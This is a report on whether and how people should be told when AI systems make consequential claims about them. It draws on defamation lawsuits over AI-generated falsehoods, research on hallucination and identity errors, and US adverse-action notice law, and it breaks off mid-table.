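# Notifying people when AI systems make consequential claims about them

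## What counts as a consequential claim, and what it means to notify someone

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because an AI-generated Google summary falsely listed him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac says the summary drew on articles about another man with the same last name. He learned of it only when the First Nation confronted him with it, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).

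AI systems constantly describe identifiable people, mostly to someone other than the person described. A search engine answers a question about a named person, a lender buys a score for an applicant, or a caseworker opens a machine-written summary of a file. The problem of notification is whether anyone should tell the person described, and who could do it.

In this report, a claim is a statement, score or inference about an identifiable person. It is consequential if it could change how others treat that person in work, credit, housing, law, safety or reputation. A claim can meet this definition before anyone has acted on it and whether or not it is true, so a true statement that someone has a criminal record is as consequential as a false one.

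Whether a person is "identifiable" can be hard to judge from a language model's output. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, discuss the output "Mia Müller has lied". If the model has only learned that "Mia" and "Müller" each tend to occur near talk of lying, they would accept that the sentence refers to nobody, even though real Mia Müllers exist. But the sentence is about a particular woman if the prompt or the surrounding text narrows the name down to her. For notification, how readers will understand the sentence matters more than how the model produced it, because an employer with a Mia Müller on the shortlist will take it to be about her either way.

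The affected person is the person the claim is about. The user is whoever asks the system and receives the claim, which in MacIsaac's case was the First Nation. The provider, such as Google, builds or runs the system. A deployer is an organisation, such as an employer or a lender, that uses the system in its own decisions. These roles can overlap. For example, if a chatbot stores a profile of its user, the user is also the affected person, but may never see the profile.

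### Three routes to harm

A false claim does its damage differently depending on who reads it and what that reader has to write down afterwards.

An AI system's claim most plainly affects someone when a stranger reads it in an answer. The stranger has no obligation to the affected person and will usually act on the answer, or not call back, without explaining why. The First Nation was unusual in giving its reason. Sometimes the reader does not even know that a machine wrote the words. Binns found out that a clickbait website had quoted him and named the wrong university only because someone pointed him to the article. He had never spoken to the site, and he and Edwards suspect that a language model invented the quotation.

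A claim can also affect someone through a score or report that feeds a decision. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, give the example of inaccurate data in a credit report, which can lower a person's credit score. The person may learn that a lender has refused them credit without ever seeing the error. US law often requires the lender to notify them that a report played a part in the refusal.

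An AI system's claim about someone leaves the least trace when it appears in a summary that a decision-maker reads and need not mention again. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, that it was fully rolled out in April 2026, and that caseworkers have no duty to check the summary against the original. If a summary omitted a threat that the applicant had described, a caseworker might refuse the claim and record only that the account lacked detail. The department says, in a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), that the summary is an aid to casework and that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim.

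The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared decisions made with and without the tool and found no difference in quality. But specialists had read every summary before the pilot's caseworkers saw it, and had withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that after the rollout, experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or about 22%. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a "failure" in 2026 may not match an "inaccurate" summary in the pilot. Either way, the pilot's result does not apply to a system in which almost nobody removes bad summaries before caseworkers see them.

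### How a model comes to state something false about a person

A language model's answer depends partly on chance. The model picks each next word at random from a probability distribution, so one question can produce several different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

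Their explanation is statistical. The paper proves that a model's error rate when it generates text is at least roughly twice its error rate when it is used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that make this sorting easy. Birthdays are harder because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after initial training should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could make the model decline more often, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score than declining. The bound applies to models fresh from initial training,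 not to finished products, but it suggests that models are more likely to make errors about people whom the web mentions once or twice than about celebrities.

Search does not remove the problem, because a model can find the right page and misread it. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above the search results, linked to the institution's list of inductees, which included Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. In a more serious example, now in litigation, James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges but has not yet proved that an AI Overview stated he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends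 Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint in October.

Models also merge two people into one, as apparently happened to MacIsaac. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two passages about figures from the Mongol world described the same person. Qwen, a Chinese model, scored 94% when it saw only the context and 88% when it also saw the names. All 13 errors it made with the names merged two different people, and it had avoided ten of them without the names. A similar name outweighed contextual evidence that the two were different. Medieval names in several scripts are a hard case, though, so these results are a poor guide to error rates for living people.

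The last common cause is outdated training text. It ends at some date, so a model can state something that used to be true as if it still were.

### Eight kinds of error about a person

Magnussen and Böhme sort these failures by what the system gets wrong about the person. They identified eight dimensions from cases in AI incident databases, data protection complaints and earlier research. The examples below are theirs, some real and some invented.

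| Dimension | What goes wrong | Generated claim | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The system invents something about the person | A former student accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment | He has no connection with sexual harassment |
| Role | The event is real but the person's part in it is wrong | Brian Hood was a criminal in a bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank | He was the whistleblower |
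| Relation | Two real parties have a different link from the stated one | Mark Walters was treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation | The foundation gave him an award |
| Identity | Namesakes trade facts or become one person | One Senator Grundy served in the US Senate in both the 1830s and 1930 | Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy served a century apart |
| Time | A date is wrong or the information is stale | Nicola Sturgeon launched an independence campaign as Scotland's first minister in December 2024 | She resigned in February 2023 |
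| Location | The place is wrong | Alice lives in the United Kingdom | She lives in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Context | A true detail appears in the wrong setting | Bob Marley told an interviewer that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from his song |
| Inference | The system concludes more than it has grounds for | Alice is a mother | She is a woman without children |

One output can fail in several ways. Magnussen and Böhme cite an invented claim that the activist Robby Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot, and an added judgement that he was unfit to raise his children. Role errors seem especially dangerous for people whose names appear alongside crimes because of their work. For example, Microsoft's Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of offences he had covered.

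Errors in any of the eight dimensions can be harmless or serious. A wrong town is usually harmless, but not when it helps match someone to a stranger's criminal record. Errors of inference are perhaps the hardest to notice, because the claim often sounds like a reasonable guess. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models that write personalised text from a few facts about a user, and found that 35% to 49% of their claims about the user went beyond the evidence. In the five models that accumulated such guesses fastest, later updates removed at most 5% of them.

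The taxonomy describes kinds of error but doesn't show how common each one is. Magnussen and Böhme found very few documented cases, and in many of those somebody had complained to a provider or begun legal action. A collection like this can include only people who found out about the error. In one case, a Norwegian man complained to Norway's data protection authority about ChatGPT's statement that he had killed two of his sons. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) lists no decision or fine so far.

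### What notice is, and what it is not

Notice is a message to the affected person that someone made or used a claim about them. It differs from several other protections that often appear beside it in policy documents, as MacIsaac's case shows. Notice would have told him that Google's summary listed him as a sex offender. Access would have let him ask Google what its systems produced about him. An explanation would have told him that the error came from articles about a different MacIsaac. Correction would have stopped the summary from appearing again. Google does provide a general disclosure, a line of small print under each AI Overview warning that AI can make mistakes. That line reaches the user but not the affected person, and it names nobody.

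The difference between notice and access matters most, because access depends on a request and people rarely ask about a claim they have no reason to suspect. Access also works best on stored records, and a chatbot's answer may not exist until a user asks the question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes seven states of information, from collected through inferred and generated to acted upon, and argues that traditional data governance covers only the collected kind.

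British asylum claimants have none of these protections for the summary. According to Alsherif and Deen, nobody tells them that AI is in use, and they cannot see or correct the summary. Illingworth points out that they are allowed to correct the interview transcript, but the official reads the summary. There is also no general disclosure, as the tool does not appear in the government's public register of algorithms.

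A complaint goes from the affected person to the provider, the opposite direction from notice. Even a good complaints process can't serve as a system of notice, because it helps only people who already know that a claim has been made about them.

### Every claim, or only the false ones

A duty to notify could cover every consequential claim or only false ones. The narrower duty has some appeal because it would produce far fewer messages and would spare a man with a real criminal conviction a reminder each time a stranger looked him up.

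A duty to notify people only about false claims requires the notifier to know the truth before sending anything. Magnussen and Böhme note that the model often has no access to the truth about a person, particularly when no reliable sources on that person exist. The affected person is normally the best witness, but the notifier would have to decide whether the claim is false before contacting them. The duty also would not cover claims that cannot be checked as true or false, such as Magnussen and Böhme's example "Bob is a cruel person".

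A system could notify people whenever the cited pages do not support a claim, which would avoid having to determine whether the claim is true. If Keene's account is right, comparing the claim with the Wikipedia article would have caught the error without any knowledge of Keene. But such a rule could also flag many true claims. At The New York Times's request, the startup Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in February 2026. It judged 91% of the answers accurate, but 56% of the accurate ones linked to pages that did not fully support them. Out of a hundred such answers, about 51 would be true but poorly supported and 9 would be false, so flagging every unsupported answer would raise at least five false alarms for each real error. The ratio for claims about people could be quite different, because the searches were general-knowledge questions, Google disputes the benchmark,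 and Oumi did the checking with AI, which makes mistakes. A support check would also do little for MacIsaac, since the articles did describe a sex offender of that name.

A duty to notify people of every consequential claim is much easier to meet than one limited to false claims, because the notifier can leave the recipient to judge whether the claim is true. The notifier only has to recognise that an output concerns an identifiable person and a subject such as crime or employment. Adverse action notices already work this way, because a refusal triggers them whether or not the report was right. The drawback is that people would receive many messages, mostly about true or harmless statements.

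### The argument for a duty to notify

The case for a duty, of either breadth, rests on three premises.

1. People can contest only the claims they know of.
2. They cannot observe most of the claims that generative systems make about them.
3. Someone else can observe those claims and tell them at acceptable cost.

If all three hold, the person who could act on a false claim can't find it, and someone who can find it could pass it on with little effort. This leaves open who that someone should be. In MacIsaac's case, it was the user. His lawsuit alleged that Google never contacted him or apologised, the Saskatoon radio station CKOM reported in May 2026, but in December he had said that the company had apologised. He dropped the suit on 29 July, according to Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

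People cannot contest a claim they do not know about, though an advocacy group or a regulator can sometimes act for them. Even then, individual remedies tend to require that the affected person knows. In March 2026 EIN, a British immigration law service, reported on a legal opinion that the Home Office's asylum tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. Open Rights Group welcomed the opinion as opening the way to challenges by applicants who believe that AI played a part in their assessment, but applicants who have not been told have little reason to believe this.

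The other two premises are empirical, and the evidence that follows bears on both. Either could be false. People might be able to find most of what AI systems state about them by asking the systems themselves. It might also be impossible for anyone else to pick out the claims that matter without reading everyone's conversations or sending more notices than people would read.

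## How long people go without knowing

A false claim can pass through six steps. The system produces it, someone other than the affected person reads it, that reader acts on it, the affected person finds out, they complain to the provider, and the provider corrects it. Detection delay is the time from when someone first reads the claim to when the affected person finds out about it. A chatbot user is waiting for the answer, so they read the claim almost as soon as the system produces it. A stored score or case summary can stay in a file for months before anyone reads it.

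Lawsuits are the best source of dates because lawyers have to record them. Three cases against Google provide dates for most of the steps. Robby Starbuck, the activist whom an AI system falsely placed at the Capitol riot, sued in Delaware over answers from Google's chatbots. Two publishers in Munich went to court over AI Overviews that linked them to subscription scams. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued over AI Overviews that described a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. The company says no such lawsuit existed. Two of the three cases concern companies, but false claims about companies arise and spread much as claims about people do.

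The dates below come from *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Starbuck, 2025), Munich Regional Court (2026) and *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (Wolf River Electric, 2025). The dates from the two American cases are alleged.

| Step | Starbuck | Munich publishers | Wolf River |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | October 2023, according to the chatbot | Unknown | Unknown |
| First reading by someone else | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
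| First consequence | No dated one | No specific one | First dated loss on 3 March 2025 |
| Discovery | 13 December 2023 | By 20 January 2026 | About 2 September 2024 |
| Complaint to Google | 13 December 2023, then lawyers' letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025 | 2 February 2026 | None mentioned before the lawsuit of March 2025 |
| Correction | None by October 2025 | Different text by the hearing on 23 April 2026, injunction on 28 May | None by 12 March 2025 |

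None of the three could establish when the claims first appeared. Starbuck got his date of October 2023 from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, when he asked whether it had ever lied about him. The same answer included a claim that Google had apologised to him, which he says is untrue. A language model does not normally have access to its conversations with other users, so Bard may well have made up the date too.

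Product launch dates set firmer limits on these delays. Google opened Bard to early users on 21 March 2023, so Starbuck went under nine months without knowing. AI Overviews reached the American public in May 2024, so Wolf River's delay was under four months if it did find out in early September. The feature reached Germany in March 2025, so the publishers' delay was no more than about ten months.

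### Finding one claim does not reveal the next

On the day in 2023 when Starbuck learned that Bard had tied him to a white supremacist, he posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help and failed. A Google spokesperson later told reporters that most of his allegations concerned Bard's hallucinations, which the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*.

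But the 22 outputs he sued over all date from 14 August to 17 October 2025. By his account, Google's newer models, Gemma and Gemini, produced accusations very different from Bard's, including the rape of a minor and a shooting in a car park. He could not have learned of these from the old claims. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) observed that the lawsuit leaves unclear what false information, if any, Google's systems gave out between February 2024 and July 2025. So even a public figure who already suspected the product has no dated output from a period of about seventeen months.

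It is also unclear who typed most of the questions behind the 22 outputs. If Starbuck or his lawyers did, they saw each answer as it appeared, and its date doesn't show how long strangers had been reading similar ones. He does describe two other readers. In 2025 a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his businesses asked him if several women had really accused him. One member of the group had found an AI-generated biography. Google's AI had also led a stranger who approached him to believe that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Starbuck doesn't give an exact date for either conversation or say when the two people had read the claims.

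### From complaint to correction in Munich

The Munich publishers sent a lawyer's letter 13 days after the first saved search. Google answered the accompanying email the same day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointing to a web form. The publishers resubmitted the complaint through the form. A search on 10 February still returned a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

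By the hearing in April, the Overview had changed and now warned readers not to confuse the publishers' shop with a dubious business. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that there was nothing left to forbid. The court disagreed and granted most of the injunction, 115 days after the letter. Google says it will appeal, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

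One of the court's reasons was that the Overviews varied from search to search, and Google could not rule out that the old claims would return. This also makes such claims harder to detect, because someone who searches their own name may see a harmless answer and wrongly conclude that everyone else sees it too.

### Wolf River's lost customers

Wolf River Electric says its employees discovered the claims around 2 September 2024. The Overview they found said that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices, and cited four pages. According to the company, none of the pages mentioned such a lawsuit, and two did not mention Wolf River. Those two were about a real lawsuit against other solar businesses.

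A press account, Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, describes the discovery differently. Sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts late in 2024 and pressed the former customers for a reason. The customers said they had read about a settled lawsuit in Google searches. Executives searched for themselves only after that. The two accounts could both be true if different employees found out at different times. But if the press account is right about the order, the company lost business before it knew why.

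The losses that Wolf River itemises all came later, in the days before it sued:

- On 3 March 2025 a customer cancelled a $39,680 solar system and referred to lawsuits that appeared when he googled the company.
- On 4 March a prospective customer turned down a $26,400 proposal, having read online that the attorney general was suing.
- On 5 March a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, although the chief executive had explained that the claims were false.
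- On 11 March a non-profit organisation ended a solar project worth $147,400 and a lighting project worth $26,644, citing several lawsuits with the attorney general's office.

The cancelled contracts add up to about $364,000. The non-profit's words, as Wolf River quotes them, do not mention Google, so the link to the Overviews is an inference in that case. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The lawsuit itemises no contract from 2024. Some of the difference may come from customers who left without explaining, but Wolf River will find those losses the hardest to prove.

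Google denies defaming Wolf River. Futurism's *Pants on Fire* quotes Google's statement that it acted quickly as soon as it found out about the problem. Wolf River's lawsuit mentions no earlier complaint, so Google may have learned of the claims only when Wolf River sued, six months after discovering them. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

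### Who finds out, and who is missing from the record

Most of the people in this report found out because somebody had a reason to tell them. The First Nation had to explain to Ashley MacIsaac why it was cancelling his concert. Three of the four deals Wolf River itemises were with customers who had already signed, so they had to tell the company they were leaving. An acquaintance alerted Binns to the invented quotation attributed to him. But the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT described as a killer learned of it from his own query.

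In other cases, it is less clear how people found out. Starbuck does not say how he first came across Bard's answers. The Munich publishers' evidence includes emails in which one man sent another the Overviews, but the judgment doesn't explain who they were or which of them noticed first. *Defamation in the AI Era*, an overview by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how a false claim about the radio host Mark Walters came to light. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The journalist had the real document to check the summary against, as few employers or landlords would, and worked out within about ninety minutes that it was untrue.

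Like Magnussen and Böhme's collection, this sample omits everyone who never found out, which can make delays look much shorter than they are. Suppose AI systems make false claims about a hundred people, ten of whom find out within two months and ninety of whom never do. Every recorded delay would then be two months or less. Recorded delays also can't be longer than the products have existed, so a case involving a tool launched in 2024 can't involve a five-year delay until 2029.

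The sample is also small. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counts at least six AI defamation lawsuits in the United States over two years. People with an audience or a business are probably over-represented among those who sue. Starbuck's public profile gives strangers a reason to approach him, and Wolf River has sales staff who can ask a customer what went wrong, but a job applicant has neither.

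Court records probably distort the time to correction in the opposite direction. In 2025 Google's AI named a Sydney newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer in a case the illustrator had drawn. Google quickly corrected the error, according to UTS. An error corrected that quickly is less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so the cases that reach court are probably the ones that took longer to correct.

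### Why outsiders cannot count the readers

Starbuck says 2,843,917 unique users received falsehoods about him, a figure that came from Gemini itself. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot he accused of constant invention. Insurance Journal's *Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements* (2025) reports that a Google spokesperson had earlier said a creative user can prompt a chatbot into a misleading answer.

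Adams nevertheless let the number stand for the time being. At that stage, a Delaware court has to accept an allegation that is merely possible, and the judge could not rule out that Gemini tracks its users and had counted correctly. The number is also suspicious because Starbuck's lawsuit lists it among outputs from September 2025 but also presents it as the total on the day he sued, six weeks later. A real count would probably have grown in between.

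Nobody outside Google can produce a better figure for how many people received false claims about Starbuck. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and estimate how often the false claim appears, but that does not show how many other people have asked it. Google holds the records of what users typed and received, but it would still have to search them for answers about Starbuck and decide which were false.

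Search suggestions give outsiders a weak hint that others have been searching for a claim. When someone typed Wolf River's name, Google suggested adding "lawsuit". Wolf River cites Google's explanation that such suggestions reflect real searches, which implies that other people had been asking. In Munich, the publishers' name brought up the German word for "scam". The suggestions don't show how many people searched, but they steer more people towards the question that produces the false answer.

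### How many readings it takes

A simple model shows how long a claim can stay hidden when few readers speak up. Suppose each reader independently tells the affected person with probability p. The chance that all n readers stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the person finds out is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The figures below are illustrative, because the true value of p is not known from any of the cases.

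| Chance that a reader tells | Readings until discovery is more likely than not | Readings for a 95% chance | Time to pass one half at one reading a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | Nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | Nearly 58 years |

The number of readers matters as much as their willingness to speak up. At a thousand readings a day, a celebrity would have a better than even chance of hearing about the claim within a day, even if only one reader in a thousand told them. A private person whose name comes up once a month, perhaps because they are looking for a flat, could wait for years. Only answers that contain the claim count as readings, so if the model includes it in one answer out of five, 69 readings take about 345 searches.

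The independence assumption fails in several ways, most importantly because affected people differ in how likely their readers are to speak up. If half of them have readers who speak up 2% of the time and the other half have readers who never do, the average is still 1 in 100. But after 69 readings, only about 38% of affected people have found out, and further readings can never raise that share above half. Differences among one person's readers matter less, because that person needs only one reader to speak up.

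Readers also influence each other. When one member of the mothers' group looked up Starbuck, the whole group heard the claim, and only one member asked him about it. A group might be more likely to include someone willing to speak, or each member might assume that another will. The content of the claim matters too. People may find it easier to ask a solar company about a lawsuit than to ask a neighbour about a sexual offence. If so, the most damaging claims would have the lowest p.

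The chance that someone finds out about a claim can also change over time. In February 2025 a Reddit user repeated the claim that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and another user who had just interviewed there wrote of "major red flags". The company also alleges that competitors passed the claim on and that customers reported it to the attorney general, as some of the Overviews had suggested they do. Each repetition gives the affected person another chance to come across the claim, although by then more people believe it. But a system update can remove a claim before anyone tells the affected person, who may then never learn why they lost a job or a tenancy.

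### What delay does to legal rights

A person who finds out late may have lost the right to sue. Tennessee allows one year to sue for written defamation, and Delaware and Minnesota allow two. England and Wales allow one year, though a judge can let a late claim proceed. In these places the period normally starts when the defendant publishes the statement, even if the affected person doesn't know about it. In Germany, the ordinary limit is three years from the end of the year in which the person learned of the statement, or would have learned of it if they hadn't been grossly negligent.

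Under the model, if there is one reading a month and each reader has a 1-in-100 chance of telling the person concerned, that person has an 11% chance of finding out within one year of the first reading and a 21% chance within two. The deadline for the first publication would pass before most people in that position knew they had a claim.

#### One publication or thousands

Whether a later reading starts a new time limit for suing depends on what counts as a publication. In 1849 an English court let the Duke of Brunswick sue over a 17-year-old newspaper article because his agent had just obtained a copy, and the court treated that sale as a new publication. This meant a publisher could never be sure that an old article was safe from a lawsuit, so most American states adopted the single publication rule, which treats a whole edition as one publication with one starting date. New York's highest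 court applied the rule to the web in 2002, holding that a report on a website is published only once, no matter how many people open it later. England adopted a single publication rule in 2013.

This rule fits poorly when a model generates a new answer for each reader. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, generally treats each communication to a new person as a separate publication, with an exception for a single edition, broadcast or similar mass communication. A chatbot's answer is more like a letter to one recipient than an edition. The wording differs from one answer to the next, and sometimes the substance does too. Wolf River collected Overviews that gave different dates for the supposed lawsuit, April 2022 and March 2024.

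There is precedent for treating each reply to a query as a separate publication with its own limitations period. In 1998 the Tennessee Court of Appeals declined to apply the single publication rule to a national data bank of reports on doctors, which released information only to hospitals and others entitled to ask for it. An AI provider could argue that a web server also assembles a page anew for every visitor, and that small changes of wording shouldn't revive an old legal claim. This argument is stronger for an AI Overview that thousands of people see in nearly the same form than for a private conversation with a chatbot.

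The provider has a further argument under English law, because the 2013 statute covers any later statement that is "substantially the same" as the first. Rewording alone would therefore not restart the limitation period, though a materially different manner of publication could. The statute applies only if the first publication was to the public, and an answer to a single user may not count as that.

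In Starbuck's case, Google did not raise limitation in its motion, so Judge Adams did not rule on it and let the case proceed on other grounds. The 2023 outputs were about two years old when Starbuck sued, close to or beyond Delaware's limit and well past Tennessee's. Delaware generally applies the shorter limit when a non-resident sues over a claim that arose elsewhere, and Starbuck lives in Tennessee. But he based his claim only on outputs from the ten weeks before the lawsuit. Those outputs made new accusations, so they would probably count as new publications even under a strict rule. The question is harder when someone discovers that a system has been repeating the same false sentence for three years.

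Even if every answer starts a new time limit for suing, a person who learns of a false statement late may not benefit much. They can query the system today and get an answer well within the limit, but they may have no evidence that anyone else received it, which defamation requires. Others may have read the damaging answers too long ago for the person to sue, and nobody may have kept a copy.

#### When the clock waits for discovery

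Some American courts don't start the time limit for suing until the person knew, or should have known, about the statement. They usually apply this discovery rule only to statements the person had little chance of finding. In 1975 the Illinois Supreme Court applied it to a credit report that Dun & Bradstreet had sent to its subscribers. In 2007 the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to an oral history, even though fewer than ten copies had gone out, because the publication was not confidential.

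The discovery rule might or might not apply to generated answers. A provider could argue that anyone can type a name into a chatbot, so the affected person had every opportunity to look. But the person cannot retrieve the answer that a stranger received last year, and asking the same question now may produce a different one, which makes a private answer even harder to find than a library copy. The case for the discovery rule seems strongest for systems that the affected person cannot query at all, such as an employer's internal screening tool. It is weakest for a public search page that shows everyone much the same Overview.

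Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on consumer reports, a person must sue within two years of discovering a violation or five years of the violation itself, whichever comes first. The earlier version had a general limit of two years, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *TRW v. Andrews* (2001). An impostor had applied for credit using Adelaide Andrews's details, and the agency TRW had issued four reports in response. She found out in May 1995, when she tried to refinance her home, and sued in October 1996. The Court ruled that the two years did not run from her discovery, so she was too late to sue over the two earliest reports. Congress replaced that limit with the current ones in 2003.

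The present rule would suit freshly generated answers fairly well, if the Act applies to them. Each report that breaks the law can be a separate violation, with its own five-year period. Someone who learns of a report after four years still has a year to sue over it. After six years they have lost that claim, but they might still be able to sue over a more recent report. If, as the model assumes, a report is read once a month and the person has a 1-in-100 chance of being told each time, about 45% of people would find out within five years of the first reading. That chance, p, should be close to one when credit is refused, because the Act requires notice in those cases.

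## Laws that require notice when a decision goes against someone

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 first required American lenders to tell refused borrowers when a credit report played a part in the decision. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, to require lenders to give reasons as well. Newer laws on automated decisions borrow heavily from both.

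### A refused loan

Suppose Laura Kemp applies for a $20,000 car loan on 1 June. The lender buys a report on her from a consumer reporting agency. The agency has mixed up her file with that of another Laura Kemp, who stopped paying a credit card. The lender's software gives her a low score, and the lender turns her down.

Two neighbouring sections of the Fair Credit Reporting Act deal with notice. One, the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*, binds the agency and matters only for jobs. The other binds anyone who takes an adverse action based "in whole or in part" on a consumer report, including lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. Laura's lender must give her:

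- notice that it has decided against her
- the credit score it used, with the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers
- the agency's name, address and telephone number, with a statement that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it
- notice of her rights to a free copy of the report, if she asks within 60 days, and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it.

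This section sets no deadline for the notice and does not make the lender explain its decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does both, through rules called Regulation B. The lender must tell Laura its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application, by 1 July. It must either include its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do it and the lender has 30 days to answer. If both use all the time allowed, she would have the reasons by 29 September, 120 days after she applied.

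Lenders usually put both notices in one letter. Suppose Laura's letter lists "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", a stock phrase from Regulation B's sample form. She has never missed a payment, so she orders her free report from the agency named in the letter and finds the other woman's credit card on it. Neither law required the lender to spot the mistake, but Laura could find it because the notice gave her a reason to check and she had a right to see her report.

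### A refused job

In October Laura applies for a warehouse job, and the employer wants a background report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires more in this case. The employer must first tell her, in a separate document, that it may obtain a report, and get her written permission. If the employer plans to reject her because of the report, it must first send her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. After rejecting her, it must also give her the ordinary adverse action notice.

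The advance copy shows Laura the claim itself, such as a namesake's conviction for theft, rather than a reason derived from it. She also receives it while the job is still open. The Act does not set how long the employer must then wait. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, suggested in 1997 that five business days would be reasonable. But a consumer reporting agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the employer does not have to keep the job open until the investigation ends.

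The section that binds the agency covers public records, such as arrests, convictions and lawsuits, that are likely to hurt someone's chances of getting a job. An agency that reports these records to an employer must either notify the person at the time and name the employer, or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date.

This rule is the closest the Act comes to requiring notice of a claim itself. The source of the claim sends the notice before anyone has made a decision. But an agency can choose to follow strict procedures instead of sending notice, and then the person may hear about the record only if the employer acts on it. Any similar rule for AI providers would have the same weakness, because providers would find it easier to promise accuracy than to write to strangers.

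### Why the decision-maker sends the notice

Putting the duty on the decision-maker avoids several problems that a duty on AI providers would raise. Laura's lender knows who she is and where she lives from the form she filled in. It doesn't have to work out which Laura Kemp a sentence refers to, as a provider would have to do for the output about Mia Müller. It also doesn't have to judge whether the report is true, because it must send her the letter whether or not the debt is hers. And it sends one letter per refusal, however many people have read the report.

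The drawback is that the duty starts only when someone makes a decision the law covers. The First Nation that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert was not refusing him credit, insurance or a tenancy, and had not bought a consumer report. A promoter who reads the same summary and books someone else instead has no duty to tell him.

The required notice also depends on where the information came from. A lender that refuses credit because of information from a source other than a consumer reporting agency must tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask in writing for the nature of that information. The Act has no matching rule for employers or landlords who look applicants up online. *Kistler v. Eightfold*, a lawsuit over AI scores of job applicants, is about whether an AI company's output can itself be a consumer report.

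A false report can also cost someone money without triggering a notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an insurer owes notice only if the report led it to charge more than it would have without considering the person's credit. GEICO had offered one customer the same price he would have got with a neutral score, so it owed him no notice, although a better score would have earned him a lower price. An error that makes an excellent record look average can therefore go unnoticed. Congress partly closed this gap for loans in 2003. A lender that uses a report to offer someone materially worse terms than it gives many other customers now generally has to tell that person, even if it approves the loan.

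Enforcement is also weak. Since the 2003 amendments to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, most federal courts have held that individuals cannot sue over a missing adverse action notice, which leaves enforcement to government agencies. Individuals can, however, sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if a lender fails to give reasons.

### Giving reasons for an algorithm's decision

Regulation B requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The regulation's official commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons behind a score. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, which can be taken from either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

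The two methods can produce different answers. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100 and Laura scores 75.

| Factor | Laura's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
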